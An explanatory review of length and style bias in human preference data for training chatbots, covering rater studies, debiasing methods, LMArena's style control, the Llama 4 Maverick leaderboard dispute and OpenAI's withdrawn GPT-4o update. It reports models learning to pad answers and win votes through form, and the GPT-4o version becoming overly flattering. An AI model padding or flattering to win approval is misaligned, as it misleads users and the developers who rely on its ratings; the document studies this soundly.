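Part of the answer is in the 2020 summarization data. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries written by the same model, which removes differences in skill between models. Raters chose the longer of two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model 57% of the time, and 62% of the time for news articles. The reward model scored the longer summary higher slightly more often, 60% and 65% of the time. Optimization can turn a preference of this size into a habit, as the earlier example of a 60% majority showed.

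Other human data show no preference for longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human choices between answers from Alpaca-7B, a small SFT model. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 did not rise with length either. Answers rated 3 averaged 49.7 words, and those rated 7 averaged 48.3.

One model wrote all of these answers, each at most 128 tokens long, so the raters saw a narrow range of lengths. Equal averages could also result from opposite preferences cancelling out, such as preferences for longer stories and shorter factual answers. Bansal and colleagues say their result does not mean people are indifferent to length in general.

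In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) instead had crowd workers, experts and LLM judges rate deliberately flawed answers. The 2023 version of the paper includes the prompts used to make them. GPT-4 wrote correct answers of roughly 100 words and was told to put one minor factual error into others. Overall, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

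This shows that raters can penalize an answer more for being short than for containing a mistake. It is weaker evidence that they prefer length itself, because an answer that is too short may leave out something the reader needs. Shortness is also easier to notice than a factual error, which a rater has to know the subject to catch. When Wu and Aji had evaluators judge accuracy and other qualities separately, LLM judges became considerably better at assessing accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly.

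In the most direct test, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The researchers set three intended levels of quality by asking the model for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, reasoning and other qualities. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs.

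The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and regenerated the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,500, the target for the new version was 2,500. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

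To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues used a simple model. Let L be the advantage that an excellent document gets from being longer, and Q its advantage from all other differences:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Subtracting one line from the other gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, and other differences account for the remaining 34%. These estimates are imprecise because only twelve lawyers took part. The 95% interval for the share due to other differences runs from 5.8% to 56.5%.

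The model also assumes that the reversal changed only length. Yang and colleagues point out that it may have changed more, since a longer legal document can contain more useful analysis and rewriting can alter its quality in other ways. Their result shows that a longer document from a weaker prompt can beat a shorter one from a stronger prompt, but not how much of the extra text made the document better.

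Even so, these results do not contradict those of Bansal and colleagues, because the tasks were so different. A rater can read two 50-word answers in full and check both. The lawyers compared documents that often differed by several hundred words, and in the original study they spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. Consistent with this, lawyers in the original comparisons chose the longer and supposedly better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words, and 65.7% when it was at least 962. They seem to have responded more to which document was longer than to the size of the gap.

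### The case for longer answers

A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra words are not worth having. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues for separating an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. On this account, longer answers often win because they contain more information.

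The summarization study supports this view. Raters scored four aspects of each summary separately, and preference training most improved coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary conveyed. Covering more usually takes more words. Raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary the news site published with it, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length removed about four-fifths of the difference. But when Stiennon and colleagues reread the judgments most strongly against the published summaries, they found that the raters had good reasons, since many of those summaries left out a key point or included facts that were not in the article.

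This defence can't cover every case. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers padded a list with rephrased copies of its own items. The padded list held no new information, yet LLM judges preferred it.

A correction for length should be strong enough to remove the reward for padding, but not so strong that it penalizes answers for being complete.

### Why DPO lengthens answers too

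DPO also made answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model. In the three settings that Singhal and colleagues tested, it raised the average length from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than those from RLHF.

One reason is that DPO learns from the same pairs. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, making long answers more likely improves the fit to the raters' choices. When a rejected answer is short, DPO can lower its probability by making the model less likely to stop where that answer ended.

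The form of DPO's reward makes this easier. The reward is β times the logarithm of an answer's new probability over its old one, and that logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the logarithm of each token's probability by 0.05 on average. A 100-token answer then gains a reward of 0.5, and a 200-token answer gains 1.0. Training can therefore give a long answer a higher reward than a short one without changing any single token's probability much.

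### Repairs and their assumptions

Developers can address length bias before any mathematical correction by changing the instructions to raters. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length and to choose the one that used its budget better. A 200-token summary could no longer win just by mentioning more than a 100-token one, and length had no significant effect on the quality judgments. This approach assumes that raters can follow an unnatural instruction. It also means that their choices no longer show how long a summary should be, so developers must decide that themselves. The book project set limits of 128 to 384 tokens.

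Balancing the data makes sense only if longer answers should win half the time at every difference in length. If longer answers are better on average, balancing throws away accurate judgments along with biased ones. All three of Singhal and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy after balancing, which is consistent with this, although these models were also trained on fewer pairs. Balancing does not always work, either, as RLCD and the ChatGLM team's experience show.

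A related method adds pairs of answers meant to teach the reward model to score content rather than length. Some pairs have nearly the same content at different lengths, and others have different content at the same length. The method requires changing an answer's length without changing its quality, a difficulty that Yang and colleagues also faced with their legal documents.

Singhal and colleagues also tried adding less targeted comparisons, in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different question. This reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets, including from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, without reducing accuracy. The trained models still wrote longer answers than the SFT models, and they won 58% of comparisons against standard RLHF on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

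Other repairs change the reward model. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives it two outputs, or heads, one for length and one for quality. Training makes their sum predict the raters' choices while pushing the length head to follow length and the quality head to be independent of it. Developers then discard the length head and use only the quality head for reinforcement learning. This treats anything correlated with length as bias, so if thorough answers are both longer and better, developers discard some of the credit for thoroughness along with the length head.

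For DPO, Park and colleagues (2024) subtract a charge of α per token from the reward. Working through the DPO derivation with this charge gives a new prediction for each pair:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(β·(ℓ_c − ℓ_r) + α·(n_c − n_r))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of an answer's new probability over its old one, n is its number of tokens, and c and r mark the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. Length alone then predicts a 62% chance that raters would choose it, so the model learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, length predicts only a 38% chance, and the model learns more from the pair.

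The penalty is the same for every token, but human preferences don't appear to change so steadily with length. The lawyers' choices hardly changed with the size of the length gap. In the news summaries that Stiennon and colleagues studied, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 points for their main model, whose summaries averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 points for the published summaries, which averaged 314. Developers can instead fit a curve to the relation between length and reward, then subtract it from the reward. This allows the value of extra words to level off, but it still assumes that the curve describes bias and not the real value of fuller answers.

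SimPO, another variant of DPO, divides by length instead of penalizing it. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and training pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected one's by a set margin. A 200-token answer therefore no longer gets twice the reward of a 100-token answer for the same change per token. SimPO also drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the explicit tie to the model's starting point. Averaging does not change the preference pairs, so if raters mostly chose longer answers, the model can still learn wording that leads to longer answers.

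Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for length when scoring a model, without changing the model itself. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. The length-controlled version fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, much as Stiennon and colleagues did for their summaries. The length term levels off for large differences, so making a very long answer even longer changes the term only slightly.

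The adjusted win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. This is a fairer figure for a model that pads, but it can understate how useful a model's answers are when the extra words carry facts that the reader wanted. The regression can't be used to distinguish between these two cases.

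## What raters rewarded in existing preference datasets

Singhal and colleagues suspected from the start that length mattered and designed their experiments around it. Such experiments can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to test. But researchers and developers have published many thousands of raters' choices, which others can search for properties that the chosen answers tend to share.

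Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, looked for a short list of principles that a language model could use to reconstruct raters' choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied a more statistical method to seven datasets. For each of five of these datasets, they compared the ten strongest features from each method. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from the earlier method. The principles did not include, for example, the preference for headings and lists among visitors to LMArena, a public site for voting on chatbot answers.

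### From two answers to a named feature

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each preference pair, Movva and colleagues embed both answers and subtract one list from the other. The result represents how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret any of its 1,536 numbers.

They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each difference using only a few of 32 learned features, four on average. This restriction favours differences that recur across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis and the other using none. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of the property and negative if answer B does.

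To find out what a feature stands for, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong and ask it to describe what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then gets this description and 300 other pairs, and marks which answer in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

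The raters' choices come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b·z + c·d)

Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. With d included, b describes how the feature relates to raters' choices at a given difference in length. Movva and colleagues convert b into a change in win rate, which is how much more often answer A wins when it has more of the property than when B does. A change of +19 points means that an answer with the property beats an equally long one without it about 59.5% of the time and loses about 40.5% of the time.

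The seven datasets differ in who chose and what they chose between:

- LMArena contains visitors' votes between answers from two chatbots.
- In Community Alignment, raters compared four answers from one model, which the researchers had prompted to express diverse values.
- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- PRISM contains ratings of 21 models by people from many countries.
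- The Reddit dataset treats a comment as preferred if it got at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival.
- PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety.
- The Tülu 3 mixture is preference data for the Tülu 3 models.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because raters may choose between those answers based on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. Their findings therefore apply to advice, opinions, creative writing and similar requests.

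### How much a few features predict

The researchers compared the features with a reward model that they fine-tuned on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The reward model averaged 0.766 and the features 0.672. By the researchers' calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement available from the full embeddings.

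Individual datasets varied widely around these averages. The features accounted for 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on HH-RLHF learns a good deal that the features don't capture. Some of that may depend on the prompt, which isn't used in computing the features.

Some Community Alignment raters also explained why they chose an answer. An LLM judge found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random. This is decent evidence that the features often describe something raters noticed.

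### Layout, directness and stance

Across the datasets, raters preferred answers that were direct and on topic, and they preferred structured layout to paragraphs of prose. The table lists the main features related to layout, directness and taking a stance, with the change in win rate associated with each, in percentage points, after adjusting for length.

| Concerns | Dataset | Property of the answer | Change |
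|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Layout | Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Directness | Community Alignment | Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +36 |
| Directness | Reddit | Concise, direct advice without a request for clarification | +31 |
| Directness | HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
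| Directness | HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a specific answer | −14 |
| Directness | PRISM | Several informative sentences instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 |
| Directness | PRISM | Only "yes" | −32 |
| Stance | LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Stance | Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 |
| Stance | PRISM | Definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
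| Stance | PRISM | Refusal to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

Most of the features about directness contrast answering with refusing, asking the user a question or changing the subject. They show that raters want the model to address the request, but not whether raters prefer answers that open with the main point or make claims without qualification.

The PRISM raters disliked both definite opinions and refusals to give any. They favoured neutral discussion of religion and a neutral tone without partisan language, each by 9 points. They seem to have wanted the model to discuss contentious subjects without taking sides.

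No feature in any of the seven lists describes a closing summary or an explicitly stated conclusion. The nearest is a generic closing question such as "Anything else?", at +8 in HH-RLHF. This is weak evidence that raters were indifferent to summaries and conclusions, because the method can detect only features that often differ between the two answers in a pair, and with 32 features per dataset it will miss rarer differences.

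The short descriptions can also be incomplete. The PRISM list has one feature for a neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions, at +5, and another for a neutral, informational tone without personal opinions, at −8. These descriptions are nearly identical but have opposite signs, so they must leave out something that mattered to the raters. Movva and colleagues recommend reading the response pairs themselves before drawing conclusions from a feature.

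Community Alignment raters disfavoured answers that emphasized sustainability, by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. For instance, a user who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event got advice to rent or buy second-hand. The raters probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

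### Where raters disagree

Movva and colleagues compared preferences across datasets by having GPT-5-mini mark which answer showed more of a given property in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Reddit and LMArena users often had opposite preferences to the raters of HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Giving a flippant joke instead of substantive advice raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users also liked informal language, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informal, expressive language. Reddit users favored answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms, but Community Alignment raters disfavored them.

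Part of this disagreement may come from the answers raters saw, since they can't express a preference about tone if every answer has the same tone. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, so its pairs differ in tone and in willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model to give answers reflecting diverse values, and its pairs differ more in subject matter, such as luxury versus budget recommendations.

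Developers often combine several datasets for training. If one rewards jokes and another penalizes them, the signals may cancel out or push the model in a direction that neither group of raters wanted. Preferences clearly conflict on refusals, since HH-RLHF raters preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, while the strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, at −31 points.

Movva and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns this dislike of refusals from the votes. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. It scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Its other scores barely changed. Since only the labels differed, the original model must have learned much of its unsafe scoring from those votes.

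Raters also disagree within a single dataset, and in Community Alignment they disagreed most about layout. Prose instead of lists was the least popular feature overall, but its effect varied between raters about twice as much as any other feature's. An estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and a model trained on the pooled choices would mostly give these people lists. Layout, unlike politics, is fairly safe to adapt to the individual. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of a rater's conversations slightly improved predictions of that rater's other choices.

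### Ratings of short answers in PRISM

PRISM contains individual ratings along with what the same people said they wanted, so it allows a closer look at form. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and collected the data in November and December 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered some conversations towards personal values or controversial issues. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings.

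It influenced them anyway. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 opening answers by 21 models to 1,396 participants. They measured 12 properties of each answer and fitted this equation:

rating = conversation + Σ (weight × property) + model + screen position + error

The conversation term is the same for every answer to one prompt, so the weights depend only on comparisons between answers that one person rated side by side. The model term accounts for any tendency of participants to like some models better overall. Each weight is the difference in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation, which measures how much answers to the same prompt typically differ.

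| Property of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists, headings and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off endings or repetition) | +1.58 |
| Praise or validation, such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Caution, such as "it is important to note" | +0.05 |
| Refusals or disclaimers, such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

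Length had the largest weight, but it rarely determined a rating by itself. In half of the conversations, the highest and lowest ratings were at least 52 points apart. Which model wrote an answer and where the answer appeared on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding all 12 properties raised this to 25.6%.

The weight on length was also larger for longer prompts, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. In later turns, where participants rated two answers from the same model, longer answers still did better, by 1.84 points per standard deviation.

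These weights are associations, and raters may prefer a longer answer because it explains more. This is especially plausible in PRISM, where the median answer had 57 words and a few more may add a reason to a bare reply. Movva and colleagues' PRISM features fit this reading, since raters penalized a bare "yes" and rewarded several informative sentences. Chen and colleagues had no measure of correctness to separate useful detail from padding.

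The small weight on lists is less certain. Movva and colleagues found a slight advantage of 5 points for PRISM answers that gave a single high-level response without lists or steps. Their regression did not adjust for which model wrote an answer, and their feature combines layout with generality, so the two results may not conflict. In any case, a 57-word answer has little room for layout. Neither result shows how people would rate the long answers with many headings that current assistants can produce, or whether another 500 words would still improve ratings.

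### What people said they wanted

Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and safety 81, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54. The survey didn't cover length or layout.

Chen and colleagues tested whether these priorities predicted what people rewarded. They matched each of seven qualities with something countable in the text, such as caution phrases for safety, or numbers and capitalized words for factuality. If priorities predicted rewards, someone who put unusual emphasis on safety would have given caution phrases more weight. On average, people's priorities made almost no difference. An increase of one standard deviation in a quality's relative importance changed the matching weight by 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

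The text measures were too poor to support the conclusion that people don't know what they want. Numbers and capitalized words, for example, were almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had judged the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, the average effect of stated priorities rose to 0.93 points. People who cared more about factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

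Some of this effect reflects general quality, because models with a good reputation for one quality usually had one for the others too. After Chen and colleagues removed this shared component, the effect fell to 0.29 points but remained clearly above zero. Stated priorities are therefore informative about qualities that people perceive in an answer, but not about features that a program can easily count.

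The two are connected, because people's impressions were somewhat related to form. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and answers with lists as more helpful and creative. These links were weak, and the impressions may be partly accurate. Even so, a rater trying to choose the more informative answer may often choose the longer one without wanting length itself.

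### Written requests about length

A person's relative priorities had no detectable relationship to how much that person rewarded length. Written comments were more informative. After each conversation, participants described what had been good or bad and what they would change. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers, while 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

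The researchers then compared each person's requests with that person's ratings in other conversations. If someone asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations and never asked for longer ones, their fitted weight on length is about 3.1 points lower than that of someone who made no such requests. That is a large difference, given an average weight of 5.56. The link held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it isn't just people explaining ratings they had already given. Oddly, requests showed no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation.

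One likely reason for the difference is that a request for a shorter answer specifies length, while the word "helpful" doesn't specify what would help. Comments about layout might work the same way, but the estimate for lists and headings was too uncertain to tell.

The search for requests missed roughly four out of five, and an independent reader agreed with about three-quarters of those it found. These errors may partly explain why the comments added so little to predictions of individual choices. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the comments improved this by 0.13 percentage points, while changing to a better general model improved it by 1.11 points.

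People seemed to differ in how much they valued length. If the weights they gave it follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Chen and colleagues estimated, about 9% of participants would have rated shorter answers higher, other things being equal. But each participant had only about six conversations, too few for the researchers to tell reliably who these people were. So few ratings also can't separate lasting preferences from the momentary ones that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes, which raters form on the spot from whatever stands out in an answer. Still, the link between earlier requests and later ratings suggests that some people have a lasting preference about length.

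### Training a model on these ratings

Two years after the original study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model learns from such ratings. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, and trained it further on the PRISM data with DPO. One version learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, and another also learned a separate adjustment for each person. They then brought back 530 of the original participants, who talked to the models without knowing which was which.

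Participants preferred both versions to the original Llama model and to one given a description of the user in its prompt. Adjusting the model to individuals added little beyond the pooled training, much as Chen and colleagues found for predictions.

Both versions had also become wordier, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user) and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The wordiness is expected given the weight on length, even though the original researchers had limited answers to 50 words. The sycophancy is harder to trace to the ratings, because praise and validation phrases had almost no weight in Chen and colleagues' analysis. A list of stock phrases may be too crude to detect flattery, so a developer who checked the PRISM data only for such phrases could have missed the problem before training.

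## Public votes on chatbot answers: LMArena and Compar:IA

Unlike PRISM, public voting sites do not limit the length of answers. The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or for a tie.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, but it scores each language model instead of each answer. On the usual scale, a language model that leads another by 400 points is ten times as likely to win a vote between them as to lose it.

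Developers have strong reasons to want a high score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ranking had become the de facto standard for comparing chat models and greatly influenced the press, the industry and research. Between 14 and 21 November 2024, first place went from a Google model to an OpenAI model and then to another Google model.

Voters' preferences can influence a model in two ways. Developers can collect visitors' prompts for training, because the site sends them to the competing models, often through the developers' own servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts. Developers can also try several versions of a model and release the one voters like best, without training on any votes.

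### Adjusting the scores for length and layout

In 2024, the research group that then ran the site tried to separate what voters thought of a model's style from what they thought of its substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds terms for length and layout to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · z_f)

Here β is a model's score before conversion to points, z_f is how much more of feature f answer A has than answer B, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The four features are the numbers of tokens, headings, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together from the votes. The difference between two models' β values predicts how a vote would go if their answers had the same length and layout. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses the same idea with an LLM judge.

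Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), then rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Before rescaling, the length difference is 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

| Weight on | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
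| Adjusting for layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Adjusting for length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, an answer that is longer by that much has about 28% higher odds of winning, since e^0.249 ≈ 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes and A's answers are typically one unit longer, A's log-odds of winning are 0.405, and length accounts for 0.249 of that. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a 54% win rate at equal length.

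The weights on layout fell sharply once the regression included length. Longer answers tend to have more lists and headings, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to layout.

The adjustment changed several models' ranks:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
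| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had tied with much larger ones but fell well below them after the adjustment. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the layout adjustment than from the length adjustment, although length had by far the larger weight. A model's change in rank depends on the style of its answers as well as on the weights, and Opus presumably used less layout than its rivals. In a separate ranking for difficult prompts, Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

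LMSYS warned that these results are observational. Like other corrections for length, style control can't separate useful detail from padding. LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomized trials, which could separate the two.

### Emoji and tone

By 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended style control to the number of emojis and the tone of the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was told to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject.

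After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone still had a strong positive weight even when the regression left out layout. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants the model to be rude. So at least some of the preference for expressive answers comes from people who asked for that expressiveness. The win rates between tones also don't seem to be adjusted for which models wrote the answers. If stronger models happened to be more cheerful, the win rates would overstate how much voters prefer a cheerful tone.

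Arena now publishes its text ranking both with and without style control. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used both versions, as they stood on 16 July 2026, in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French voting site Compar:IA. Compar:IA applies style control to its own ranking by default.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its ratio of performance to cost "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed they could download this version, but the released model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers.

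Three days later, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, the site said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its policies and to add the released model to the ranking.

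The released Llama 4 model came in 32nd. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in the published contests were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It adds that neighbouring models' scores were often very close, so a drop of 30 places overstates how much less often the released version won.

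Meta's announcement does not explain how the company customized the experimental version. The customization may have changed the content of the answers as well as their style, so the drop can't be attributed to style alone. But the experimental version also lost ground when Chen, Chiang and Li adjusted for layout, emojis and tone, which suggests that part of its lead was associated with the form of its answers. The released model did better on tests with fixed answers than its place in the vote ranking might suggest. At its release it ranked 15th of 101 models on a combined index of such tests, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, though the index and LMArena cover different sets of models.

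### Choosing among many variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on LMArena in the month before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that voters saw Cohere's model less often than others. They argue that private testing lets a developer submit many variants and publish only the best score. This is a form of best-of-N selection in which voters, rather than a reward model, rate whole models instead of single answers.

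To see how much luck could affect a score, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model that did well on different tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the importance of these results. The copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was within the expected noise. LMArena also rejects the paper's simulated gains, because the researchers chose the spread of the variants' scores themselves. The paper is also inconsistent about these gains, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena puts the gain from selection at around 11 points after 50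 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes come in.

The two sides are partly talking about different gains. When a developer picks the highest of several scores, some of the lead is luck. The intervals for the Aya copies were roughly 20 points either way. If 27 identical models had errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would land about 20 points above its true score on average. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the part of the lead that is due to luck.

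Fresh votes do not remove real differences between the variants, so one that voters prefer for its cheerfulness will keep its advantage after release. LMArena says that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Whether this holds for a more cheerful variant depends on whether voters are right to prefer it. LMArena plans to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrive, which deals with only the part of the score due to luck. Willison objected that LMArena's first replies did not address the incentive to cherry-pick, which he considered the most interesting point in the paper.

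The researchers also tested the effect of training on data from the site. They fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data while keeping the total amount of training fixed, then tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the site, with an LLM judge instead of voters. As the share of LMArena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that a gain on ArenaHard doesn't guarantee a gain in real votes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned the judge's preferred style or became better at the kinds of questions visitors ask.

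### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A developer with a popular product can collect votes without a public site. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI shows some users a new model before its release to see whether they like it. In April 2025, both kinds of feedback contributed to an update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit its sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

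OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift.

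Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

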